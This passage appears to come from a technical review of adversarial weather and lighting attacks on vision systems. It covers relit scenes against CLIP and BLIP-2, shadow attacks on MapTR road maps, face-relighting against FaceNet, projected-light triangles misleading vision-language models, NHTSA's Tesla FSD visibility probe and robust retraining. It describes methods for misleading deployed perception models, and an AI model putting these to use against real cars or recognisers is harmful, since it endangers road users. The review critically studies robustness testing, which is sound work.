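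GPT-4o's instructions mention physical consistency, which neither the fog study nor TACTIC's study asked people about. But the table combines everything into one number, so a score of 2.11 could reflect a misplaced shadow, smeared wool on a sheep, or just an unusually dark picture. Liu and colleagues also don't report testing whether GPT-4o can recognise inconsistent light. They could render a scene correctly, render it again with one shadow pointing the wrong way, and compare the scores. This matters because GPT-4o is a vision-language model, and ITA is meant to show that such models misread pictures in unusual light.

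*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* uses two smaller models, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, as judges. For each picture, the model described the scene, listed up to three signs of realism or its absence, answered yes or no to whether the picture was realistic, and gave its confidence. Wang and colleagues used 200 pictures of each kind, without labelling them for the models. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

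| Pictures | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nuScenes | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| The researchers' own road footage | 100% | 100% |
| MIRAGE | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Pixel attack | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Roadside patch | 8.5% | 0% |

Both models rank the three attacks in the same order. When it comes to individual pictures, though, they agree poorly. Wang and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

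κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reported values are between 0.12 and 0.18. The following counts for 200 pictures are invented, but they give approval rates close to MIRAGE's and a κ in that range.

| | Second judge: realistic | Second judge: unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
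| First judge: realistic | 139 | 21 |
| First judge: unrealistic | 29 | 11 |

The judges agree on 150 of the 200 pictures, or 75%, which is only slightly more than chance would produce. The first judge accepts 80% of all pictures and the second accepts 84%. If each had judged at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16, or 70.4%, of the pictures. So κ is (0.75 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.16. The first judge rejects 40 pictures, and the second rejects only 11 of those, compared with about six expected by chance.

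Wang and colleagues respond that κ understates agreement when almost all the answers are yes. This is a known property of the measure and a fair defence for the clean pictures. The defence is weaker for the pixel attack, which their range appears to include. The two models accepted 52% and 28% of those pictures, so the answers were not lopsided, and κ could have reached 0.53 at those rates.

Wang and colleagues claim only that the ranking of the categories is reliable. That is reasonable, because averaging over 200 pictures can produce a stable ranking even when individual results are noisy. But a tester shouldn't use either model alone to decide which generated pictures to keep, because a positive result from one is weak evidence that the other would give the same result. The study also had no human raters to show which model was right when they disagreed.

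The ranking also doesn't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the generator. MIRAGE's pictures passed 14 to 17 percentage points less often than clean ones, but all of them had been redrawn by MagicDrive, a diffusion model. The comparison included no pictures that were redrawn without an attack, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the redrawing. Wang and colleagues write that steering the search towards shadows or wet roads improves realism, but they give only one approval rate per judge for MIRAGE, so the results don't show whether steered pictures passed more often than unsteered ones.

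### Whether the test is still valid

How realistic a picture looks does not determine whether it is a fair test. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the labels the system can output. They point out that a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be a valid input for an animal classifier, because it is recognisable as an animal. A perfect photograph of a car would be invalid for the same classifier because it does not show an animal.

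Validity is also different from label preservation. If a generator redraws a right-hand bend as a left-hand bend, the image is still a valid picture of a road, but the original steering angle is now wrong. Dense fog can have the opposite effect, making the image an invalid input even though the label for a hidden pedestrian is still true.

Riccio and Tonella tested five tools that generate inputs for image classifiers, using three classification tasks, two automatic validity checkers and 220 human assessors. Some of the tools change pixels directly, some search the latent space of a generator, and one redraws handwritten digits from adjustable curves. The automatic checkers classified 84% of the generated inputs as valid. The inputs did not always keep their expected label, although all five tools are designed on the assumption that they do.

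These figures shouldn't be applied directly to generated snow or relit streets, because the only tool in the study with a lighting effect, DeepXplore, only brightens or darkens the whole picture uniformly. But weather attacks rely on the same assumption about labels, and it failed for tools that mostly make smaller changes than a translation network does.

The automatic checkers matched human judgement 78% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when most inputs are valid. If people accepted 84% of the pictures, a checker that accepted every picture would agree with them 84% of the time.

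Both checkers use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from the same pictures as the system under test, so it reconstructs familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. A checker rejects any picture whose reconstruction error is above a threshold. One of them, SelfOracle, originally a monitor for driving systems, sets the threshold by fitting a curve to the errors on the training pictures, so that, for instance, only 1% of those pictures would count as invalid.

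This approach suits weather testing badly. A steering model trained on sunny footage needs tests in snow because snow was missing from its training data, but an autoencoder trained on the same footage may well reject a real photograph of a snowy road. Riccio and Tonella found a milder version of this problem: the checkers had trouble with simple pictures that differed from the original dataset but that people still considered valid. The checkers also had trouble with datasets of complex, detailed images, and street scenes are usually complex.

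For driving tests, checking the road itself is more useful. Baresi and colleagues compare road outlines, which bear directly on the steering label, so an image with an unfamiliar sky passes as long as the road keeps its shape. No equally simple check exists for captions, because the right caption may mention the weather or the time of day.

### How realism changes as attacks get stronger

The face-relighting study shows the trade-off most clearly, because Zhang and colleagues measured harm and quality at the same four strengths. The table shows the change in each from the original CelebA photographs, with harm measured as the fall in FaceNet's AUC.

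| Limit ε | Fall in AUC | Rise in NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.101 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.272 | 1.47 |

Up to ε = 0.2, the attack has almost no effect and barely reduces measured quality. It does serious harm only at higher settings, where quality also drops. Zhang and colleagues call the quality loss slight, which fits the lower settings better than the highest one.

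Machiraju and Balasubramanian found a similar pattern with adversarial fog. Giving the steering term more weight ruined the pictures, but they judged this by eye and published no human ratings for the heavier weights. Their 48% figure therefore applies only to the lowest of the three weights they tried.

Liu and colleagues also note that naturalness generally falls as accuracy does in their own results. This holds when random lamps are compared with optimised ones, but hardly holds across target models. ITA's optimised pictures score between 2.11 and 2.17 for naturalness on all four versions of CLIP, while the fall in accuracy ranges from 14 to 51 percentage points, depending on how robust the version is.

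LightD is an exception to the pattern. When Yang and colleagues calculated gradients from three sizes of light image instead of one, the attack on BLIP-2's captions became stronger, and NIQE improved from 8.87 to 8.26. An attack can get stronger because it changes the picture more or because it searches better, and only the first has to reduce realism. NIQE's other faults make this single result hard to rely on, but the nearly equal NIQE scores of the random and optimised faces also suggest that a better search need not reduce realism.

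TACTIC and MIRAGE report realism ratings at only one attack strength, so they can't show how realism changes with strength. MIRAGE's images differed more from the originals as Wang and colleagues relaxed the search limit, but this doesn't show that they became less realistic, because adding a large, accurate shadow would also increase the difference.

### Checking the physics directly

None of these scores measures whether shadows point the right way, whether fog thickens with distance, or whether a wet road reflects what stands above it. BRISQUE and NIQE work on small neighbourhoods of pixels, while these properties depend on how distant parts of a picture relate to each other. People and vision-language models can look at the whole scene, but in the studies they were asked for a general impression.

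A tester could check each property using geometry. The sun is so distant that its rays are practically parallel, so upright posts on level ground all cast shadows in the same direction. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a bollard one metre high casts a shadow 1.7 metres long. If a driving dataset records the time and place, the tester can calculate where the sun was. Wang and colleagues propose comparing shadows with the sun's position and the time of day as a defence against attacks like theirs. They don't report applying this check to MIRAGE's own pictures, which could have shown whether the shadows its search found were physically possible. A shadow that crosses from one camera's view into the next should also line up.

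For fog, the tester usually has both the clear picture and the foggy one. The standard fog equation then gives the transmission at each point:

t = (I − A) / (J − A)

As before, J and I are the clear and foggy colours, and A is the fog's glow. In uniform fog, −ln t is proportional to distance, so it should be five times as large at 50 metres as at 10. The check is approximate because a sunny photograph contains direct sunlight and hard shadows that real fog would remove.

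A generator can make tarmac dark and glossy, as if wet, without putting any reflection in the right place. A wet road acts as a rough mirror. If a traffic light hangs 5 metres above a flat road, 30 metres from a camera mounted at 1.5 metres, its reflection should appear on the road about 7 metres in front of the camera. In the picture, the reflection should be directly below the light and probably stretched into a vertical streak.

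The tests of IC-Light, of the face relighters in *FusionRelight* and of Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog compared generated pictures with correct renderings or real photographs, but only at ordinary settings. An adversarial search moves towards settings that make the target model fail, where the generator may be much less accurate than it is on average. To check this for ITA, a tester could place the three optimised lamps in a computer-rendered room, calculate the correct picture, and compare it with IC-Light's. If CLIP made an error on IC-Light's picture but not on the correct one, the error would come from the relighting model and not from the lamps.

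## Reproduced lighting, real footage and deployed cars

Researchers can use a computer rendering to check whether a generator drew a lamp's light correctly. A real lamp provides a stricter test because its light is always physically possible, and the camera records shadows and highlights that a formula may leave out. Zhang and colleagues tested their face-relighting attack with a real lamp, but on only one volunteer.

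### A computed light from a real bulb

Zhang and colleagues photographed the volunteer with a fixed camera and ran AQ-ARA, the version of the attack that adjusts nine lighting coefficients directly, to find a light that would mislead FaceNet. A robotic arm then moved a bulb into place. A program drew a plain sphere under the computed light and another under the light it estimated from the camera's current view. The brightest point on each sphere gave the direction of the light, and the size of the bright area gave its distance. The arm adjusted the bulb until the two spheres matched, and the camera took a new photograph.

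FaceNet gave the original photograph a similarity of 0.7099 to a reference picture of the volunteer. The digitally edited version scored 0.3107, and the photograph taken under the bulb scored 0.5896. The edit therefore lowered the similarity by 0.399 and the real light lowered it by 0.120, about 30% as much. The real light would have prevented a match at a threshold of 0.6, but not at 0.5.

Some of the effect may have disappeared because one bulb can't reproduce the computed light. A distant lamp is described by three numbers, two for direction and one for strength, and these determine all nine lighting coefficients, whereas the search could adjust each coefficient separately. The rest may have disappeared because the formula renders the face inaccurately. It leaves out cast shadows and shine, and it depends on estimated surface angles.

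To help separate these explanations, the researchers could estimate the light in the final photograph and use the formula to apply it to the original picture. If FaceNet gave the result a similarity near 0.59, the formula would be fairly accurate and the bulb would have produced a milder light. A similarity near 0.31 would mean that the formula exaggerates what such a light does to a face.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial light is reproducible because the edited and real pictures look very alike. But FaceNet's scores for the two differ by 0.28, so pictures that look alike to a person can still differ in ways that affect the recogniser. The trial also needs a physical baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that random relighting had only a slight effect, but they describe no photographs with the bulb in random positions and no second photograph under the original light. A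 blink or slight turn can also change FaceNet's score, so such a movement could have caused part of the 0.12 drop.

With those controls, a single trial could show that a real lamp can weaken a match for at least one face, but not how often this happens. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate from 2.5% to 100%.

### Chalk on a closed road

MIRAGE's physical trial tested marks on the road, not shadows or wet surfaces. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* describes how the researchers mounted a 360-degree camera on a car and filmed a private university road that they had closed to traffic. They split the footage into six views like those in nuScenes and ran MIRAGE on one frame, once to hide lines and once to create false ones. For this trial, they steered the search with the phrase "patterns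 on the ground".

Two team members then copied the rough shape, position and extent of the main patterns onto the road in chalk. They didn't try to match the colour, texture or edge sharpness. The car drove over the road again, and MapTR generated new maps.

| Goal | Map from MIRAGE's digital pictures | Map from the chalked road |
|---|---|---|
| Hide lines | Every road element disappeared | The central divider disappeared, but both road boundaries remained |
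| Invent lines | A dense web of false boundaries appeared | A false pedestrian crossing appeared around the car, with a fragment of false boundary on the right |

The chalk broadly changed the map in the direction Wang and colleagues say they intended, since one map lost a line and the other gained some. But the attack meant to hide boundaries left both boundaries in place, and the most prominent false object was a crossing rather than a boundary. If any missing line counts as success for one goal and any extra line for the other, an attack could fairly easily succeed by chance.

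MapTR also makes many mistakes without chalk. A fair comparison would need several passes over the clean road, to see how often MapTR misses the central divider anyway, and passes over chalk marks of the same size and brightness in arbitrary shapes. If the arbitrary shapes had the same effect, MIRAGE's search would have contributed little. The paper reports neither control. It also says in one place that the second pass took place in the same lighting window, but in another that the time of day had changed.

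Even a well-controlled version of this trial would test the effect of marks on roads, not of weather or light. Chalk adds pale pigment that stays in place, whereas a shadow darkens the road without changing its colour much and moves with the sun, and water darkens the road and reflects what is above it. Pale lines on tarmac also resemble road markings, so MapTR's false crossing may be a fairly ordinary error. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work by Tencent, a Chinese technology company, in which irregular lane markings misled Tesla's Autopilot.

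Natural shadows would be easy to test on the same road. A camera car parked there for a day would record the shadows of trees and buildings moving across the road, while the correct map stayed the same in every frame. If MapTR's errors moved with the shadows and disappeared when clouds covered the sun, light would be a much more likely cause than it is in the chalk trial.

### A patch of projected light

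Zhao and colleagues used real light in Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks (MSLA), a method that projects a small coloured triangle into a scene to mislead a vision-language model. The triangle is easier to reproduce than the lighting of a whole scene, because only one patch has to match the digital design. It is also less like ordinary lighting, since the sun and street lamps rarely produce sharp-edged coloured triangles. The results are therefore evidence of a physical attack, but they provide little evidence of how the models perform under ordinary changes in light.

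For the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues filmed everyday objects for 5 to 7 seconds from a fixed position and counted the frames that each version of CLIP labelled wrongly. They report error rates for individual examples but no overall rate across a set of objects. As with *DeepRoad*'s footage, the frames of one video are far from independent, so a rate of 90% could amount to a single successful trial.

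EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP had higher failure rates in the videos, while OpenAI's CLIP had lower rates and its attention stayed on much the same areas as before. OpenAI's CLIP had been the most vulnerable of the four models in the digital tests, so the digital ranking did not predict the physical one. A likely reason is that the digital triangle imitates a lamp poorly. The physical examples may also have involved different objects for different models, in which case the change in ranking would be weaker evidence about the models themselves.

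Projected light also misled models that write captions and answer questions. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. Zhao and colleagues took these examples from frames in which the models had failed, so the examples show that such errors can occur under real light but not how common they are. Neither the physical nor the digital tests have a baseline of random triangles, so the contribution of the search is unknown.

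### Errors in unaltered footage

Looking for failures in unaltered pictures also takes the generator out of the experiment. Wang and colleagues ran MapTR on 6,008 nuScenes samples, each with six camera pictures. MapTR missed at least one road boundary or lane divider in 97.5% of the samples, and it missed an average of 2.6 boundaries per sample. Most of these errors only cut off part of a line and did not change the planned path.

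They then tested the planner on the worst samples: 50 in which MapTR had mostly missed lines, 50 in which it had mostly invented them, and 50 with a balance of both. The planned path left the road in 24% of the missed-line group and 28% of the mixed group, but they don't give a figure for the invented-line group. Under MIRAGE's attack to hide boundaries, the path left the road in 52% of scenes.

Wang and colleagues describe the natural rates as smaller but of a similar order. That comparison makes natural failures look more common than they are, because the 52% comes from 100 scenes chosen at random, while the 150 samples with natural errors are the worst 2.5% of a collection of 6,008. The two published natural rates amount to 12 and 14 samples. If the groups don't overlap, those 26 samples make up 0.4% of the collection, so the path leaves the road in at least that share of unaltered samples.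 The true share is probably far below 28%, since most of the collection has milder map errors.

The selected samples may also come from only a few streets. NuScenes provides two samples per second from 20-second drives, so one difficult junction could account for a dozen of the 50 worst samples.

Another problem with the comparison is that the paper defines leaving the road in two ways. In the main text it means crossing a boundary that MapTR predicted from the clean pictures, and in the appendix it means leaving the true road area. The first definition can't work well for unaltered pictures, because the planner is already designed to avoid those boundaries, so the natural rates probably use the true road. If the attack rates use MapTR's clean map instead, the 28% and the 52% don't measure the same thing.

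None of these figures isolates the effect of light or weather. Wang and colleagues chose samples by the errors in the map, whatever their cause, so a sample could have ranked among the worst because a lorry hid the kerb. NuScenes includes drives in rain and at night, so comparing error rates between those drives and dry daytime ones would have been more informative, provided the roads were similar.

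Their own footage addresses the question more directly. They recorded about 20 minutes of driving in sun, under cloud, through strong shadows, on wet roads and in tunnels, and took two frames a second, which would give about 2,400 frames. They looked through the results and found boundaries missing near strong shadows and false lines on unusual surfaces. They don't report how many frames contained such errors, or how many frames with strong shadows produced a correct map. If strong shadows had no effect but appeared in 60% of the frames, about 60% of the errors would still occur in those frames.

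Wang and colleagues argue that MIRAGE's errors are unlikely to be products of the generator because the same kinds of failure appear in real and generated pictures. The real footage does show that MapTR can make serious mistakes without a generator. But a map can go wrong only by omitting, adding, misplacing or mislabelling a line, so two maps can contain the same kind of error for completely different reasons. Stronger evidence would be the same cause in both, such as MapTR omitting the same kerb when a real shadow fell in the position and at the angle that MIRAGE had found.

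### Comparing generated weather with real weather

Datasets of real bad weather make that kind of comparison possible on a larger scale. ACDC, released in 2021, contains about 4,000 street photographs, split almost evenly among fog, rain, snow and night, with pixel-level labels for objects and surfaces. Each photograph has a companion picture of roughly the same place in clear conditions. A tester can add fog to the clear picture with a generator, then run the same models on the generated and real fog. The cars and pedestrians will differ between the two pictures, but the buildings and road should match.

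The comparison has to cover several models, because generated fog can help choose between models even if it understates the accuracy of all of them. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of pixels each model labels correctly.

| Model | Real fog | Generated fog, random settings | Generated fog, optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | 20 |
| B | 64 | 55 | 41 |
| C | 58 | 51 | 33 |
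| D | 49 | 40 | 12 |

Generated fog with random settings lowers each model's score by 7 to 9 points more than real fog does, but the models rank in the same order in both. In optimised fog, model A drops from first place to third. The search may have found a kind of fog that is rare in the dataset and causes A to fail, or it may have found a flaw in the generator to which A is unusually sensitive. Looking for real photographs with about the same fog density and brightness as the optimised fog could show which is more likely.

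A test that covers only a few models can easily reproduce their real ranking by chance. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. *DeepRoad* and TACTIC, the search over weather styles, each tested three steering models. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so a perfect match would be much less likely to be chance.

ACDC also includes masks for areas whose content is uncertain, so a tester can score them separately from the clear areas. This helps when fog hides an object completely. A model that fails in the clear areas has missed something a person could identify from the picture.

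ACDC's labels are suited to testing models that name objects and surfaces, not models that steer. Testing a steering model would require recordings of people driving the same road in clear weather and in snow, which would also show whether the correct steering angle changes. ACDC's proportions also don't reflect how often bad weather occurs. About a thousand of its pictures, a quarter of the dataset, show fog because its creators chose to include that many.

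### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Crash investigations provide evidence from cars already on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which detects the road and other traffic using only cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). It described the suspected fault broadly, as a failure to react appropriately when visibility falls.

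NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on March 18, 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative step, after which the agency can seek a recall or close the case. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and a narrower suspected fault. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether FSD fails to detect that poor visibility has impaired its cameras, and fails to warn the driver properly.

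The agency has counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and plans to analyse six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert is of little use. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking, then needs about 56 metres to stop on dry asphalt. At full speed, the car covers those 98 metres in 3.5 seconds, so the driver needs at least that much warning to avoid hitting a stationary car. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, a car 98 metres away would barely be visible, so the software would have to warn the driver when it recognised the fog, before it could see an obstacle.

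NHTSA is asking whether the whole system detects that its output may no longer be reliable, whereas most of the experiments on generated weather measure whether a model's output changes when visibility falls.

Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. NHTSA also cites Tesla's April 2025 statement that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it had concerns about both the original and updated systems.

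NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on July 2, defines reduced visibility as being caused by something the car cannot clear, such as fog, dust or a strong light source. It notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. Much of the research on driving models has concentrated on rain, snow and night, and has paid little attention to glare. NHTSA asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and to alert the driver. Tesla's answers would be more useful for designing a realistic test than the number of crashes.

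In the letter, NHTSA also requests material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and NHTSA considers the document relevant to what the company understood about the limits of that approach. On August 6, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to September 23 for eight of the questions, including those about this document, the individual crashes and Tesla's tests. The question about detection distances kept its original deadline of August 12.

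Assessing FSD's failure rate from the nine crashes would require the distance people had driven with it in glare, fog or dust, and a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD switched on and off, but not for a breakdown by visibility. If people used FSD mainly on clear days, a rate based on its total mileage would understate its risk in poor visibility.

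The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that Tesla's records may also miss some of the most serious crashes, because its automated reporting system receives nothing if a crash destroys the equipment that transmits data.

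Deployed cars have crashed in glare and airborne dust or fog that nobody had optimised, but these crashes don't confirm any particular failure that a search has found in generated weather. The investigation has not yet established a defect. NHTSA has asked Tesla for video of the crashes, which testers could use to check generated conditions much more closely. They could add glare to clear footage of the same road and see whether FSD stops detecting the vehicle ahead at about the same distance as in the crash.

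## Training on generated light and weather

Crash videos could provide a check on a generator against a few real scenes, but retraining allows a broader check. If training on generated fog makes a model better in real fog, the generator must have captured something about fog. Retraining is also a defence that, unlike the filters tried against MIRAGE, changes the target model rather than the incoming pictures.

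An improvement alone is weak evidence that the generated weather is accurate, since extra training or more varied pictures can help a model even if the weather is wrong. A fair test is to train a second model for the same amount on other pictures, then compare both models on real footage.

### Fog from the same generator

Machiraju and Balasubramanian used their adversarial generator to add fog to the training frames of both steering models, trained the models on the result, and tested them on foggy versions of the test frames. The mean deviation in steering-wheel angle fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians (104 to 10 degrees) for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 radians (108 to 11 degrees) for the Comma AI model.

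The test fog came from the same generator as the training fog, so the models may have learned that generator's tint and texture and little about fog. They may even have learned to use traces of the road hidden in the generated fog, like the details that Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's maps. Machiraju and Balasubramanian didn't test the retrained models in real fog, and their real foggy pictures, from Zurich, had no matching sunny frames from which to measure a deviation. Recording a driver's steering on one road in both sun and fog would have allowed a test in real fog.

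A small deviation also doesn't mean that a model steers well, since a model that always returned the same angle would have a deviation of zero. The paper gives both models' test errors before the retraining but not after. The averages may also hide large deviations. For the retrained Comma AI model, the standard deviation is 0.7 radians, more than three times the mean. Those figures would fit a model that didn't deviate at all in 92% of frames and deviated by about 150° in the other 8%.

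The experiment tested retraining as a defence only against fog from the earlier generator. It doesn't show how well the retrained model would resist a new generator that an attacker trained against it.

### Training against the worst settings

Robey and colleagues build the search into training. Their method looks for model weights w that make

average over (x, y) of [ max over z in Z of L( f_w(G(x, z)), y ) ]

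as small as possible. The inner maximisation is the attack described at the start, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. G is a MUNIT network that they train beforehand on unlabelled pictures of both conditions. One version of the training loop works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs in the original conditions.
2. Draw random settings for each photograph, generate the changed pictures, and add up the model's errors on them.
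3. Repeat step 2 k times and keep the settings that gave the largest total.
4. Calculate how each weight affects the error on those pictures, plus a chosen fraction of the error on the originals.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce this sum, and move on to the next batch.

A second version replaces the random draws with k steps of gradient search. A third trains on all k random pictures, without searching for the worst settings.

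The first version is closer to the third than it sounds because it compares totals for whole batches, in which easy and hard draws largely cancel. With 64 photographs in a batch and k = 10, the chosen settings would raise the average error by only about a fifth of the standard deviation for a single photograph. Choosing the worst of ten settings separately for each photograph would raise it by about one and a half standard deviations.

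Most of the weather in the experiments is artificial. For instance, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 52% to about 74% in snow drawn by a program. For four tests with real variation, Robey and colleagues sorted photographs of house numbers and German traffic signs by brightness or contrast, then trained classifiers on the low-brightness or low-contrast photographs and tested them on the high ones. The table shows the percentage of test pictures classified correctly.

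| Real shift, low to high | Ordinary training | Training against pixel attacks | Worst of random settings | All random settings | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, brightness | 30.5 | 36.2 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 52.2 |
| House numbers, contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 55.2 |
| Traffic signs, brightness | 40.3 | 34.7 | 50.4 | 48.3 | 64.8 |
| Traffic signs, contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 55.1 |

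Random generated settings raised accuracy by 8 to 40 percentage points on real photographs, so MUNIT had learned something useful about these shifts. But MUNIT was also trained on unlabelled examples of the high group, unlike the ordinary classifiers. A domain-adaptation method that used those examples reached 60% on house-number brightness but only 15% on traffic-sign contrast. The table also doesn't include a comparison with photographs simply brightened by a program, which might have worked nearly as well. "Brightness" here means the average pixel value, so a photograph of a white wall can count as bright in ordinary light.

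Gradient search did better than random settings in only one of the four tests, and for house-number contrast it was no better than ordinary training. Robey and colleagues note that this is the opposite of what researchers usually find with pixel attacks. This may be because the harder search finds less realistic pictures. In another test, on house-number brightness, accuracy fell from 82% with one step of gradient search to 76% with five.

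Another experiment supports using retraining to judge a generator. Robey and colleagues saved copies of MUNIT at eight points in its training, from 10 to 4,000 steps, and used each copy to train classifiers for the house-number contrast shift. The earliest copy produced noise, and its classifiers did about as well as ordinary ones. Classifiers trained with later copies were more accurate on the real high-contrast photographs.

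The settings in Z also limit what the models learn. For traffic signs, Robey and colleagues restrict each of MUNIT's eight style numbers to between −1 and 1. Only about 5% of the codes sampled in MUNIT's own training have all eight numbers in that range. This restriction excludes the extreme codes that a search like TACTIC's might reach, but also most of the variation MUNIT learned to produce.

### Learning light from matched photographs

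Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn perturbation sets from pairs of pictures of the same scene before and after a change. Such pairs are easier to collect for changes in artificial light than for changes in weather. The paper's lighting data covers about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights.

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder receives two photographs of a scene and summarises the change of light in a code of 256 numbers. A decoder, g, tries to rebuild the second photograph from the first one and the code. Another network sees only the first photograph and predicts the range in which codes for it should fall. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt photograph and codes that stray from the predicted range. Afterwards, the allowed changes to a photograph x are

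S(x) = { g(z, x) : |z| ≤ ε }

where the length of z is measured from the centre of the predicted range, in units of its spread. Wong and Kolter call S(x) a perturbation set.

They require that such a set contain a close match for each real changed photograph, and that random draws from it be reasonably likely to produce the real changes. They prove that a sufficiently low training loss ensures both, but neither property rules out impossible pictures. A set containing every possible image would meet the first requirement perfectly. The second concerns typical draws, whereas an attack searches for the worst one.

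Wong and Kolter used the set to train models that label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. The table shows the percentage of pixels labelled correctly in 30 test scenes. About half of the real lighting changes in separate validation scenes had codes within the median limit (ε = 7.35), and all had codes within the full limit (ε = 17).

| Training pictures | Real light | Worst generated light, median limit | Worst generated light, full limit |
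|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed real light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| All the real lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random generated light | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst generated light | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Training on random generated light improved accuracy under real light by 4.3 points over training on a single fixed light, so the generator had captured something about real light. Training directly on the real photographs gained 8 points. The generator had learned from those same photographs but seems to have lost some of their information.

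Training on the worst generated light instead of random generated light added 10.7 points on the generator's worst pictures at the full limit, but only 0.2 points under real lamps. Wong and Kolter observe that at the full limit the attack starts to cast dark shadows that obscure objects, so part of the gain may come from pictures in which the material is hard for anyone to see.

Generated pictures did better in a test on small photographs with 12 artificial effects, including snow, frost and fog. Training on random pictures from the learned set gave 90.5% accuracy on new affected photographs, compared with 87.7% for training on the affected photographs. But simple programs produced all of these effects, and a network can probably imitate a program more easily than it can imitate real light.

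### What a guarantee covers

Training makes a model harder to fool, but a better search might still succeed. Wong and Kolter therefore also calculate guarantees, using a method called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the lighting code many times, relights the photograph each time, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the winning answer has at least a share p of the votes, no change to the code smaller than

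r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 6.9, as in the lighting experiment, an answer needs about 86% of the votes for a guarantee out to the median limit of 7.35.

At that limit, 12.4% of pixels had a label that was both correct and guaranteed. The guarantee came with lower ordinary accuracy. Under real light, the voting model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 37.2% for the model trained on one fixed light.

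The guarantee covers every picture the decoder can produce from a given photograph with a code inside the limit, including pictures that no search has tried. It relies on sampling, so it has a small chance of being wrong, which Wong and Kolter set at 0.1% per picture in their test on small photographs.

A real photograph may still fall outside the set. The closest pictures Wong and Kolter could find in it had a mean squared error of 0.006 against the real ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 20 levels out of 255, which is above the usual limit for a pixel attack. The guarantee doesn't cover this difference, which could be enough to change the model's answer. It also doesn't cover the half of real lighting changes whose codes lie beyond the median limit, or any kind of light missing from the training photographs.

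The voting also starts from a reference photograph with a known code, while a camera supplies only the finished picture. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned generator isn't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately, and a proof about the generator's output can't show that it does.

### Results on real streets

Attaoui and colleagues retrained a street-labelling model on pictures from DESIGNATE, their method for searching over simulated scenes that are redrawn as realistic streets. They added up to 900 of these pictures to the 2,975 real ones and tested the model on 500 real photographs of European streets. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true car areas divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect score is 1.

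| Added training pictures | Median score for cars |
|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 0.82 |
| None, but 100 more passes through the original data | 0.84 |
| Weather generated by TACTIC | 0.84 |
| Random simulated scenes, redrawn | 0.85 |
| Searched scenes, not redrawn | 0.86 |
| Searched scenes, redrawn (DESIGNATE) | 0.90 |

The second row is the control that the fog study lacked. Longer training alone could account for a quarter of DESIGNATE's gain of 0.08. The rest seems to come from combining the search with the redrawing, because neither helped much by itself. But DESIGNATE doesn't vary the weather, so its success doesn't show that searching for bad weather helps.

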